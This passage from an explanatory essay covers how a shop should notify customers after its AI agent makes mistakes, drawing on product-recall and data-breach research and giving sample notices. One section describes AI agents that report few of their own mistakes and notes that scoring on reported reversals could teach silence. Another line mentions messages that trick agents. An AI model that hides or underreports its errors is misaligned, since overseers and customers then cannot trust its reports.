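A sudden surge of 1,000 cancellations would easily pass that test, but a routine check that flags every large cancellation and finds a mistake in one out of 50 would not. The shop could also write first to customers who opened the automatic cancellation email, since they are the most likely to be shopping for a replacement. The message should say that the shop is checking the cancellation and give a time by which the customer will hear the result.

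Sometimes a company can protect people without writing to them. At hour four, the shop's most useful step would have been to stop any refunds it hadn't yet sent, which might have spared some of the 20 customers their trouble. If an agent's action is on hold and has had no effect yet, the company usually needs to tell the customer only when the delay runs longer than they were led to expect.

Early notice matters most when the customer's deadline to act will pass before the review ends. The company then has to tell the customer about the flagged action before the deadline or extend it. It also needs a time limit on the review, because an action can otherwise stay flagged for weeks while its effects continue. The shop could act provisionally, as a bank does when it credits a disputed sum while it investigates. If the shop hasn't finished checking a cancellation by the end of the day, it could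 restore the order and ask the customer whether they still want it.

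## What a notice should say, and whether people act on it

A notice that arrives in time still fails if the customer ignores it or can't work out what to do. Product recalls provide some of the best evidence on this, because companies can count how many faulty heaters or toys people send back. In a recall, the danger usually lasts until the owner acts, whereas the shop restored its 1,000 cancelled orders without any help from customers. Recalls are a closer comparison when customers have to cancel a duplicate purchase or move money before a new charge, because they too must read the message and act on it.

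### How many people respond to a recall

Response rates to product recalls are as low as 3% in some places, according to the OECD, which runs an international database of recalls. The European Commission's *Behavioural study on strategies to improve the effectiveness of product recalls* (2021) collects figures from the US and Australian regulators.

| Country | Type of recall | Share of products returned or corrected |
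|---|---|---|
| United States | Products under $20 | About 5% |
| United States | Products over $5,000 | Over 30% |
| United States | Announced by press release | 6% |
| United States | Owners contacted directly | 50% |
| Australia, 1987–2010 | Clothing | 18% |
| Australia, 1987–2010 | Motor vehicles | 80% |

Price explains part of the variation, since few people will queue at the post office to return a $10 toy. Carmakers can also trace most owners through registration records.

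The Commission also surveyed people in ten EU countries. Of 1,147 people who remembered a recall of something they owned, 50% contacted the company, 13% threw the product away, 24% kept using it with extra care, and 13% did nothing. Those who did nothing most often said that the product was cheap (25%), that the process took too much time or effort (21%), or that they saw no risk (20%).

Of everyone else surveyed, 85% said they would contact the company if it recalled something they owned. The gap between 85% and 50% is a reason to distrust survey answers about how people would respond to a notice.

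### Direct notice and public announcements

The US figures of 50% and 6% probably exaggerate the benefit of contacting owners directly. The regulator puts a recall in the direct category only if the company can reach 95% of the affected owners that way. Companies with such complete customer records may sell more expensive products, whose owners would be more likely to respond anyway.

An experiment by the Commission is better evidence. It gave 10,013 people imaginary products, and while they answered questions about these, an email or a banner advertisement about a recall appeared on the screen. Of those who saw the email, 25% clicked on it, compared with 17% for the banner. People who clicked then saw the full notice, as either a personal email or a general announcement. Of those who saw the personal version, 72% went ahead with the recall, compared with 31% for the general one. Over both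 stages, about 18% of people would therefore go ahead after an email and a personal notice, and about 5% after a banner and a general announcement.

Discussion groups suggested this may be because people can't tell whether a general notice applies to them. A German participant would have taken a personal message to be about their own coffee maker, but a general one to be about a machine that looked like theirs. Similarly, a banner on the shop's website about "some cancelled orders" would leave customers unsure whether theirs was included, while an email with the order number would make that clear.

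A company can't directly notify people it can't identify. When the British pharmacy chain Boots recalled a product in 2002–2003, it could identify 43% of the buyers from loyalty card records. Boots wrote to those buyers and put up notices in its shops, and some managers arranged for notices in doctors' offices. If a gym finds that a stranger's agent has removed members from its waiting lists but can't tell which ones, a sign at the reception desk might reach them.

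### Whether people tire of notices

The OECD's *Policy guidance on maximising product recall effectiveness* (2020) attributes low response partly to "recall fatigue". As recalls multiply, people find it harder to spot the ones that apply to them and may stop paying attention. The guidance does not measure this effect. A study would have to show that people become less likely to respond as they receive more notices. Low response rates alone can't show fatigue, because people also ignore recalls when the product was cheap.

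Irrelevant notices may be as much of a problem as fatigue. In the Commission's survey, 42% of people remembered seeing recall information in the past two years, but only 14% remembered a recall of something they owned. So about two-thirds of those who remembered a recall remembered only recalls of products they didn't own. The results don't rule out fatigue, because the survey didn't offer having seen too many notices as a reason for doing nothing.

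People do receive repeated notices about data breaches. In *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (2016), Ablon, Heaton and colleagues surveyed 2,038 US adults for the research organisation RAND. About a quarter remembered receiving a breach notice in the past year, and half of those had received at least two. The survey doesn't show whether people paid less attention to the second notice than to the first.

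Too many notices could plausibly hide the important one, but this effect is largely unmeasured. A company can reduce the risk by writing to people only about their own orders and saying clearly in the subject line whether they need to act. This should help whether people overlook notices because they get too many or because the notices are irrelevant to them.

### Words that play down the risk

Companies often announce recalls in language that could make the danger seem smaller. The Commission's researchers found such language in 35 of the 55 recall campaigns they examined. Terms such as "voluntary" or "precautionary" appeared in 27 campaigns, and phrases such as "in rare cases" in 20.

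Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required companies to directly contact every affected customer they can identify when they recall a product. A written recall notice must follow a standard template with the headline "Product safety recall". It has to describe the product, the danger, what the owner should do and what the company offers in return, and provide a free phone number or online service for questions. It must not include anything that could reduce the reader's sense of risk, such as the expressions "voluntary", "precautionary" and "in rare cases", or a statement that nobody has reported an accident.

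The evidence for the wording rule is weaker than the evidence for direct contact because it comes mainly from discussion groups, interviews and earlier research. An Irish participant wondered whether "voluntary" described the company's decision. A Portuguese participant who read that a coffee machine might overheat expected to make another cup or two before returning it, but would never switch it on again after a stronger warning.

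The Commission's experiment also varied the content and layout of the notices. The study discusses only statistically significant results and cites none from the experiment to support the wording rule, so these variations may have made no detectable difference. A UK government report on recall messages for household appliances found little research on recalls and called for tests in real conditions. One appliance company worried that customers who saw the same template repeatedly would think they had already read the notice.

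The EU's rule would need changes before it could apply to reversals. A recalled heater is still dangerous in someone's home, so reassurance can get a person hurt. After a reversal, "your order is back" may be the most useful sentence in the message, because it stops the customer from buying the same thing twice. A rule for reversals should therefore allow only reassurance that the company has checked. A shop could write that it has restored an order, but not that the mistake "had no impact on you", because it doesn't know what the customer did in the meantime. It should also avoid "as a courtesy, we are letting you know", because that phrase, like "voluntary", suggests that the reader can ignore the message.

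### What companies write after a data breach

*You 'Might' Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed 161 notices, drawn at random from Maryland's public database, that companies sent to US consumers in the first half of 2018. Almost all were posted letters.

To measure how hard the notices were to read, they used several formulas, including the Flesch Reading Ease score:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

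Higher scores mean easier text, and scores below 60 count as at least "fairly difficult". The median notice scored 47.

| Feature | Share of the 161 notices |
|---|---|
| At least "fairly difficult" to read | 97% |
| Hedges such as "may" or "likely" about the breach or the data involved | 70% |
| A statement that the company had no evidence of misuse | 40% |
| A clear statement that the breach had exposed the reader's data | 14% |
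| The date or period of the breach | 64% |
| Credit freeze mentioned only in an appendix | 73% |

The median notice had 1,575 words, which takes about six minutes to read, and recommended eight actions. The longest list had 16. A credit freeze, which stops anyone from opening new accounts in the victim's name, is one of the strongest protections, but most companies put it in an appendix among weaker ones. Few companies explained which step to take first.

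A notice can score well on the Flesch formula and still be unclear. "Someone may have copied your data" scores about 74, which is fairly easy, but it doesn't tell the reader whether anyone did. "May" is honest when the company doesn't know either. But the shop's records show exactly which orders its agent cancelled, so its notice shouldn't say that the mistake "may have affected" an order. The shop should keep "may" for things it doesn't know, such as whether the customer has already bought a replacement.

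Readers can't judge a "no evidence" statement unless the company describes what it checked, just as they can't judge a hospital's "We have found no infections" without knowing what the hospital checked.

The people with the most to lose from a data breach seem to get the least readable letters about it. *An Investigation of the Impact of Data Breach Severity on the Readability*, by Jackson, Vanteeva and Fearon, examined 512 breaches at 281 US firms between 2012 and 2015. The more severe the breach, the longer and harder to read the letter was, and the fewer numbers it contained. The researchers infer that managers may be trying to obscure bad news, but a severe breach can also be more complicated to describe, and lawyers may take more interest in the wording.

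### Whether recipients protect themselves

Neither of these studies of breach letters measured what readers did next, but Ablon and colleagues asked people how they had responded to their most recent breach notice. About half (51%) had changed a password or PIN, and 22% had done nothing. Of those offered free credit monitoring or similar help, 62% said they had accepted. But 18% of recipients said the company had never told them what information they had lost, which makes it hard to choose a response.

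These figures rely on respondents' memory and may be too high. The survey report cites an official at Experian, which sells identity protection, who said the acceptance rate was often below 10%. Companies count everyone affected, including people who never opened the letter, which may explain part of the gap. The 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit bureau, exposed the records of almost half the US population, but Zou and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people had frozen their credit ten days later.

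People who didn't accept an offer of help gave practical reasons. Some already had monitoring from an earlier breach, and others forgot until the offer had expired. One couldn't register on the company's website, and another suspected a scam because the service asked for a credit card number. Similarly, if a shop offers to repay a bank fee, a short deadline or a long form could keep customers from claiming the money.

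Most recipients (77%) were satisfied with the company's response, and only 11% stopped dealing with it. Satisfaction is a poor measure of a notice, though, because someone can be pleased with a polite letter and still not know what to do. Respondents said they would be most satisfied by measures to prevent another breach, free monitoring and immediate notice. All three scored higher than financial compensation, and a bare apology scored near the bottom. Customers who have paid twice for one order would probably rank repayment higher, because they know exactly how much they have lost.

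Vague wording can also stop people from acting. In *An incident may have resulted in a suspected data compromise*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues asked 99 people in 2022 to imagine receiving a breach notice from their bank. Some were unsure whether they were affected because the notice was vague and looked like a mass mailing, and a few suspected fraud. Only 2% expected to do nothing, but when asked about real notices they had received, 19% said they had done nothing. One of them explained that the notice hadn't identified the card involved.

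The participants then read a statement from the bank about its commitment to protecting data. Confidence rose for 36% of them but fell for 23%, partly because some thought the bank's measures were inadequate or poorly explained. A general promise to do better can therefore make some people less confident.

Breach notices may still have reduced identity theft. In a 2011 analysis cited by Zou and colleagues, Romanosky and colleagues estimated that US disclosure laws reduced it by 6.1%. Ablon and colleagues explain that these laws are meant both to help consumers protect themselves and to push companies to invest in security by making breaches more costly. Either effect could explain the reduction, so it is weak evidence that people act on the letters. It does suggest that a duty to notify can help people who never read a notice. A shop that has to write to 1,000 customers whenever its agent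 goes wrong has a reason to supervise the agent more closely.

### How much explanation is enough

Zou and colleagues found notices that were too long yet left out basic facts, so the kind of detail matters more than the amount. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested different amounts of explanation in an online course where students marked each other's essays and an algorithm adjusted the marks to correct for markers' bias. One group of students saw only their final grade, a second also saw a short explanation of the adjustment, and a third saw the grade, the explanation, the original marks and how the algorithm had changed them.

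Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less if they saw only the grade. The short explanation restored their trust, but adding the original marks removed it again. The extra information made no difference to students who got the grade they expected.

This result supports including a short explanation when a customer has had an unpleasant surprise, as the shop's customers had. It is weaker evidence against giving more detail, because the third group received a different kind of information as well as more of it. The original marks may have given disappointed students something specific to dispute. For a student with good grounds for a complaint, the more detailed explanation was more useful, even though it lowered trust. A company that chose its level of detail only to maximise trust might leave out what a customer needs to challenge a mistake.

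More recent work on AI hasn't settled the question. The 2025 study of chatbot apologies didn't compare short explanations with long ones or test whether an explanation helped anyone correct a remaining problem.

A reasonable default for a reversal notice is one sentence on the cause, if the company knows it, and a link to a fuller account. The notice itself should include the facts of the customer's own case, because the customer needs them to check a bank statement or make a complaint.

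### The parts of a reversal notice

The evidence from recalls and breach letters supports a notice with five parts:

- **What happened to you:** the order, payment or record that the agent changed, with the date and amount
- **What we restored:** what is back to normal, so that you don't repeat a purchase or payment
- **What we have not restored:** any delay, fee or missing money, and when you can expect us to fix it
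- **What you need to do:** the most urgent step first, with its deadline, or a plain statement that you needn't do anything
- **How to reach a person:** a phone number, its opening hours and a reference for the case

Companies are most likely to skip the third part because it is the least flattering. It is also the hardest for customers to work out themselves. A customer who reads only that the shop has "issued a refund" may reasonably assume the money has arrived.

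The fourth part should normally contain one action. If there are several, the company should drop any that don't apply to this customer and rank the rest. Readers of the breach letters with eight recommendations had to do this themselves.

A contact number is useful only if somebody answers it. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), a California law, AB 1609, will require companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million to put a customer through to an employee within 15 minutes or schedule a return call. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $5,000.

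The law should help customers who have a question and can't get past a chatbot. It will help people less if they don't know that an agent cancelled and restored their order, so a right to reach a person works best with a notice. The person who answers also needs to see what the agent did, or the customer will have to explain the mistake.

Sending many notices at once could make the 15-minute limit hard to meet. If the shop emails all 1,000 customers together and 100 of them call within the hour, at six minutes per call they would keep ten employees busy for the whole hour. The shop could first email the 100 customers with late parcels or refunds, spread the other 900 emails over the next few hours, and schedule callbacks when the lines are full.

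### A notice for a late order

Suppose a customer ordered a desk lamp, and the agent's mistake has delayed it by two days. A notice in the style of many breach letters might read:

> **Subject: Your recent order**
>
> We are writing as a precaution because a technical incident may have affected some orders. We have no evidence that any customer has lost money. You may wish to check your account, delivery details and payment statements. We apologise for any inconvenience.

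Every sentence could be true, yet the customer still doesn't know whether the lamp is coming. A better version would be:

> **Subject: Your lamp will arrive on Saturday, two days late**
>
> Our AI agent cancelled your order for a desk lamp by mistake on Tuesday 2 March. We put the order back six hours later.
>
> It will now arrive on Saturday 6 March instead of Thursday 4 March. We can't deliver it sooner, and we're sorry.
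>
> If you still want the lamp, you don't need to do anything. If Saturday is too late, or you have already bought another one, you can cancel by noon on Friday for a full refund.
>
> To cancel or speak to a person, call 555-0142 between 8 am and 8 pm and quote order 48213.

The second version is about 110 words long and takes less than half a minute to read. Someone who reads only the subject line still learns the main fact. There is some evidence for using the word "Important". An appliance maker told the Commission's researchers that recall emails with "Important" or "Update" in the subject line were opened more often than some that began with the company's name. Those with "please" or a question did worst. This is one company's experience, and the word will lose its effect if the shop also uses it to advertise a sale.

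For the 900 customers whose orders will arrive on time, the shop can replace the second paragraph with a sentence confirming the original delivery date. It should keep the offer to cancel so it can find the people who bought a replacement.

### A notice for a double charge

A double charge needs a different emphasis, because the shop may finish its part of the reversal long before the customer has the money. Suppose the agent charged a customer twice for an $80 order:

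> **Subject: We charged you $80 too much, and your refund may take until 17 March**
>
> On Tuesday 2 March, our AI agent charged your card ending in 4417 twice for order 48907. You owed $80, and we took $160.
>
> We sent the extra $80 back on Wednesday 3 March, but it may not reach your account until Wednesday 17 March. We're sorry that you'll have to wait.
>
> Please check that you have enough money for any bills due before then. If our mistake causes a bank fee, send us a copy of the statement and we will repay the fee. You don't need to do anything to get the $80 refund.
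>
> To speak to a person, call 555-0142 between 8 am and 8 pm and quote order 48907. You can also find this number on our website. We will never ask for your password or full card number.

Unlike the late-order notice, which reassures most readers, this one asks them to check something today. The shop's accounts may already show the refund as complete, so an automatic message based on them would probably leave out the warning about bills. The last four digits of the card identify the payment without revealing the whole number. The final lines are for readers who suspect a scam, as some readers in the breach studies did.

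Neither notice mentions how the shop found the mistake, since the customer can act without knowing. Both name the agent but use "we" for the repair and the apology, so the customer knows the shop accepts responsibility. The apologies are short because the practical information matters more, and because an extravagant response can seem suspicious. The Commission's study cites research by Raithel and Hock (2020), who found that companies had better reputations after a recall if their response met customers' expectations than if it exceeded them.

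Before sending either notice, the shop could show it to a few people who know nothing about the case and ask whether any money is missing, what they have to do and by when. If they can't answer, the shop should rewrite the notice. Afterwards it could count how many customers cancelled duplicate orders in time and how many still paid bank fees. Counting opened emails would be less useful, because in the Commission's experiment the personal notice had its biggest advantage after people had already clicked.

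## Whether notices can be gamed

Gaming a notice means using it, or the rules for sending it, to gain an undeserved advantage or avoid blame. Customers can make false claims. For example, in the notice about a double charge, the company promises to repay any bank fee the mistake causes. This helps honest customers, but dishonest ones can learn from it what to claim. Companies can hide a mistake or play it down, and an AI agent may learn to leave mistakes out of its reports.

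### When people know the rule

Computer scientists study one form of gaming called strategic classification, in which people who know how they are being judged change whatever is measured. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, give the example of a school that has noticed that children from homes with more books do better. If the school uses the number of books to choose pupils, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

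A published rule can still work if it allows for gaming. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents would buy up to 50 more to win a place. The school can set the requirement at 150. A family with 100 books can reach it, while a family with 99 would need 51 more and gives up. The school admits the children it wanted, although some families have had to buy up to 50 useless books.

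Hardt and colleagues argue that keeping the rule secret isn't a robust solution, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. Secrecy can also hurt the people the rule is meant to favour. If the school hid its requirement of 150 books, a family with 100 wouldn't know to buy more, and the school would wrongly reject the child. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from hiding a rule the "price of opacity" and identifies conditions in which publishing the rule is the better policy.

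Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, model people who can't see the current rule and respond instead to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by a factor that can grow with how long people remember old rules. All these results come from mathematical models, so they show that secrecy can backfire but not how often it does with refund claims.

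A shop can also check what people tell it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) argues that whether people can game a rule depends as much on checking as on the rule itself. In the paper's model, a person weighs the gain from faking against its cost, the chance of being caught and the penalty.

The same reasoning applies to a false refund claim. Let *g* be the payment, *e* the effort of claiming, *p* the chance that the shop catches the claim, and *L* what a caught claimant loses on top of the payment. A false claim stops being worthwhile when *p* reaches (*g* − *e*)/(*g* + *L*). If the payment is $20, the effort is worth $2 and there is no penalty, the shop has to catch 90% of false claims. If the shop also closes the account of anyone it catches, and the account is worth $100 to the customer, catching 15% is enough.

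The shop therefore loses little by imposing harsh penalties, but some of the people it penalises will be innocent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and little checking, while someone who counts that harm prefers milder penalties and more checking. If a shop wrongly rejected 2% of 1,000 genuine claims and closed those accounts, it would punish 20 people to whom it owed money.

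### Explaining a rule that people should follow

Studies of Reddit, a site of discussion forums, suggest that explaining a decision can improve behaviour. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million posts to see what users did after moderators removed one of their posts. When users received an explanation, their later posts were less likely to be removed. Explanations from human moderators were not significantly more effective than those from bots.

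A later study by Shan and Qiu covers about 10,000 users and 99,000 posts. Users broke fewer rules after having a post removed and wrote posts that other users rated more highly, according to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026). Both effects were stronger when moderators gave an explanation or guidelines.

These users seem to have reacted quite differently from the parents with the unread books, probably in part because the forum's rules describe the behaviour the moderators want. A user who stops advertising after learning that the forum bans it has done what the moderators wanted, but the shop gains nothing when a customer who knows its $200 review limit falsely claims $199. Explaining a rule of conduct is therefore safer than explaining a test for catching people who break it.

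The Reddit evidence is weaker than the number of posts suggests. Moderators choose when to explain a removal, perhaps favouring users who seem willing to learn. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who, Why, and How* that nobody knows whether users who receive explanations accept the rules or just get better at avoiding detection. Their study of 11.8 million moderation events can't settle this. It counts users as compliant if they keep posting and moderators don't remove an unusual share of their posts, so it would also count users who had learned to evade moderators.

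Zhou and colleagues found that longer explanations reduced resistance in routine cases but could backfire after serious violations. A shop might likewise explain its returns policy in full to a customer who misunderstood it, but say less to one who sent forged photographs.

### False refund claims

Online sellers believe dishonest claims are rising. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) surveyed 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud for sellers. Of these, 64% reported an increase in "first-party misuse", in which customers dispute purchases they really made, and 61% reported an increase in abuse of refunds and other policies. The most common refund abuse was a false claim that goods never arrived. Respondents mainly blamed the rise in first-party misuse on customers learning to "game the system".

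These are sellers' impressions, collected by their own trade body with sponsorship from two payment businesses. The survey also contains some evidence against a general surge. Sellers attributed 17% of fraudulent disputes to first-party misuse, down from 20% a year earlier, and reported fewer types of fraud on average (3.8, down from 4.2). Sellers also make mistakes. About two-thirds estimated that they had treated a legitimate order as fraudulent in 2% to 10% of their fraud decisions on orders.

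Criminal cases give firmer evidence that some people exploit generous refund rules. *用AI修图造假，问商户退款索赔？* (仝, 2026), a news report from Hunan, China, describes a man who used AI to fake pictures of rotten fruit. In four months, he claimed refunds on more than 100 orders worth over 16,000 yuan, then resold the fruit, which was good. A court sentenced him to a year in prison for fraud. The report adds that some shopping platforms approve such claims automatically, even when the seller has recognised the picture as a fake.

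The man exploited a "refund only" rule, which lets customers get their money back without returning the goods. The platform had to rely on evidence he supplied, and AI made that evidence easy to forge. A company that reverses its own agent's mistake is usually in a much better position, because it already has a record of what the agent did.

### Paying $20 to anyone who asks

Suppose a shop writes to all 1,000 of its customers and offers $20 to anyone who says it charged them twice. It did charge 20 of them twice, and if they all claim, it pays them $400. If 5% of the other 980 also claim, the shop pays another $980 for 49 false claims. About 71% of the money then goes to customers it charged only once.

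If 1,000 people are told about a mistake that harmed 20 of them, and every claim pays the same amount, false claims cost more than real ones once about 2% of the other 980 people make one. False claims can easily reach that level when a mistake harms only a few of the people who hear about it. Telling everyone affected is therefore expensive if the same message offers money to anyone who asks.

The shop can avoid the problem by using its own records to decide whom to pay. The records show which 20 cards it charged again, so it can send each of those customers $20, or $400 in total, without waiting for claims. It can even publish this rule, because knowing it doesn't help anyone change the shop's payment records. The shop should still let customers object in case the records missed someone, and have an employee check each objection against the payments on that customer's card.

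Bank fees don't appear in the shop's records, so the shop could ask those 20 customers for their bank statements and ignore fee claims from anyone else. Some of the 20 might forge a statement, but at $35 a fee the shop can't lose more than $700.

The 900 customers with restored orders are harder to deal with, because the shop has no record of who bought a replacement elsewhere. If it offered $80 to anyone who said they had, all 900 would have a reason to say so. The offer to cancel the restored order for a full refund is much safer, because customers have to give up the goods to get the money, so someone who still wants the lamp gains nothing by pretending to have bought another. If the parcel has already left the warehouse, the shop should ask for it back before paying, which the platforms in the Hunan case didn't do.

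For the remaining claims, checking can cost more than paying. Sellers in the Merchant Risk Council's survey put the average cost of resolving a first-party misuse dispute at more than $80. At that price, investigating all 49 false claims would cost at least $3,920, four times the cost of paying them. But a shop that pays every small claim without checking encourages people who made false claims to make more.

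A sensible compromise is to let software approve ordinary small claims and send the riskier ones to an employee. The law professor Wu Shenkuo recommends this in a Chinese newspaper report, *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026). Staff would use delivery records and videos of the goods being packed to review large orders, new accounts and customers who often ask for refunds.

Generous compensation could encourage customers to cause mistakes. If people learn that a wrongful cancellation earns a $20 voucher, some may deliberately give the shop's agent confusing instructions to get one. Repaying only what the customer lost gives them much less reason to try.

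### Errors that companies call harmless

Companies can also game notices without forging anything. If notice is required only for errors above a certain size, a company can decide that its error was too small to count and fix it without telling anyone.

Research on cyberattacks suggests that companies do game notices. US-listed companies have to tell investors about attacks that do material damage. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Amir, Levi and Livne summarize their comparison of attacks from 2010 to 2015 that companies disclosed with ones that outsiders discovered. Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company immediately disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders revealed one. The researchers conclude that companies hid the more severe attacks. Companies most often said they had stayed silent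 because the attack was immaterial, but the researchers think they probably feared lawsuits.

Share prices alone don't prove this. Investors may have been punishing the concealment as well as the attack, and outsiders may be more likely to discover a severe attack than a minor one. But the researchers found the same pattern in companies' own estimates of the damage. They found it again with an index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach, though nobody can count the attacks that were never discovered.

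The companies that kept quiet also had fewer analysts following them, weaker governance and a lower risk of lawsuits. An ordinary reversal gets even less scrutiny because no analyst studies a shop's restored orders.

Clear rules seem to leave less room for abuse. In a later study of insider trading, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were less likely to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it when state law clearly required them to report it than when disclosure depended on their judgement. The study measured trading, not silence, but it is a reason to base a notice threshold on facts that a log can confirm. "Tell the customer if the agent moved money, or if the order stayed cancelled for more than an hour" is harder to dispute than "tell the customer if the harm was significant".

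A company could game the one-hour limit by restoring orders after 59 minutes, but that would mostly be good, because customers would get their orders back sooner. The rule would fail only if the company altered the times or left harm behind, so it also needs a log that the company can't easily edit and an exception for any known loss.

### Announcing bad news on a busy day

A company that has to disclose a mistake can still choose a day when few people will notice. In *Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions*, Foerderer and Schuetz (2022) looked for this in US data breach announcements between 2008 and 2018. They used the Wall Street Journal to measure how busy the business press was each day. They focused on busy periods that companies could have predicted, to separate planning from coincidence.

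When predictable news pressure was one standard deviation higher, companies announced 4.44% more breaches. The increase was small, but this timing was more common for severe breaches, breaches with internal causes, and breaches that exposed health data or login details. An AI agent's mistake would also have an internal cause.

The researchers estimate that the median company lost $347 million in market value if it announced a breach on an average news day, but $85 million if the news was one standard deviation busier. In the INFORMS press release *New Research Calls for Stricter Regulations, Transparency for Consumers* (2022), Foerderer recommends cutting the disclosure deadline from 30 days to three, which would leave companies fewer days to choose from.

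These results are about investors and newspapers. A customer who gets an email about their own order will hear about the mistake however busy the news is, which is another advantage of direct notice over a public announcement. But a shop could still make the email easy to miss by sending it late on the day of a big sale, when customers get many other messages. A deadline tied to the next event that matters to the customer, such as a new charge, would make this harder.

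### What notification laws change inside companies

A duty to notify can reduce the number of mistakes as well as reveal them. US states adopted breach notification laws in different years, so *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (Kim, Wang and Wu, 2024) could compare changes at companies that had become subject to a law with changes at companies that hadn't. Companies had significantly fewer breaches after a law took effect, especially if they relied heavily on sensitive customer data.

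A new duty to disclose should, if anything, bring more breaches to light, which makes it less likely that recorded breaches fell simply because companies had become better at hiding them. Companies subject to a disclosure law were also more likely to appoint executives who specialised in information technology and to repair weaknesses in their IT controls. Outside attacks and breaches that began inside the company both fell.

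A duty to notify users of reversed actions might lead a shop to limit how many orders its agent can cancel at once. The incentive would be weaker than the one created by data breach notices, since a restored order rarely leads to a lawsuit. It would disappear if the shop could easily classify its mistakes as harmless.

### Agents that report fewer reversals

The way a company scores its agents can encourage silence too. Suppose two agents each make ten mistakes, and one reports nine of them while the other reports two. If the company counts only reported reversals, the agent that reported two looks better. Training an agent to lower that number could teach it to stop reporting mistakes instead of making fewer. Many agents already say little about their mistakes unless asked, although the tests that found this didn't look for the cause. The company can avoid rewarding silence by counting reversals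 from its own logs and crediting agents for the share they report.

### What to include and what to hold back

Most of what a customer needs to know about a reversal is of little use to a fraudster, so the shop can sort the details by who would benefit from them.

| Detail | Use to an honest customer | Use to a fraudster | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order, amount and dates | Checking a bank statement or making a complaint | Almost none | The notice |
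| Remaining effects and how to get them fixed | Recovering money or avoiding a fee | Little, if the shop checks its own records | The notice |
| Cause in general terms, such as a misread returns policy | Judging whether it could happen again | Little | The notice |
| Who noticed the mistake, such as an employee | Some reassurance | Little | The notice, if there is room |
| Exact amounts or account ages that trigger a review | Almost none | Staying just below the limit | Internal records that a regulator can inspect |
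| Exact message that tricked the agent | Almost none | Repeating the trick | The developer immediately, and the public after a fix |

The last row follows a practice from computer security. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately, give it time to fix the flaw and then publish. Attackers don't learn of the flaw while it is still open, and other companies can eventually learn from it. When an online shop's agent falls for a trick, other companies are probably using the same model.

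Hall and colleagues accept that hiding how a system works can make an attacker's job harder. They object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because the flaw is still there for someone to find. For example, if the shop pays claims below its $200 review limit instantly and delays larger ones, a fraudster can find the limit by claiming $500, then $250 if that is delayed, and so on, halving the range each time. Ten claims are enough to locate any limit under $1,000 to within a dollar. Secrecy slows the fraudster down, and they may lose a few accounts, but it can't replace checking whether the shop owes the money.

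Explaining too much is also a risk. In the Chinese newspaper report, a clothes seller became suspicious of a customer's photograph of a cut-up garment and listed everything that looked wrong with it. The customer dropped the claim, then made it again the next day, and the platform paid. The list of flaws could have helped the customer produce a better forgery. The seller could have said only that the photograph wasn't sufficient evidence and asked for a video.

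A wrongly suspected customer needs a reason specific enough to dispute. "We have rejected your claim for security reasons" is too vague. "We have rejected your claim because our records show only one charge to your card ending in 4417" lets the customer send a statement showing two charges, without revealing anything about the shop's fraud checks. If the real reason is a check that the shop can't describe, or the law allows the shop to withhold the reason, an employee who can see the whole file should review the decision.

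Someone outside the company should also be able to inspect whatever it leaves out of a notice. Otherwise, the company could hide its agent's mistake by calling the details part of its fraud controls.
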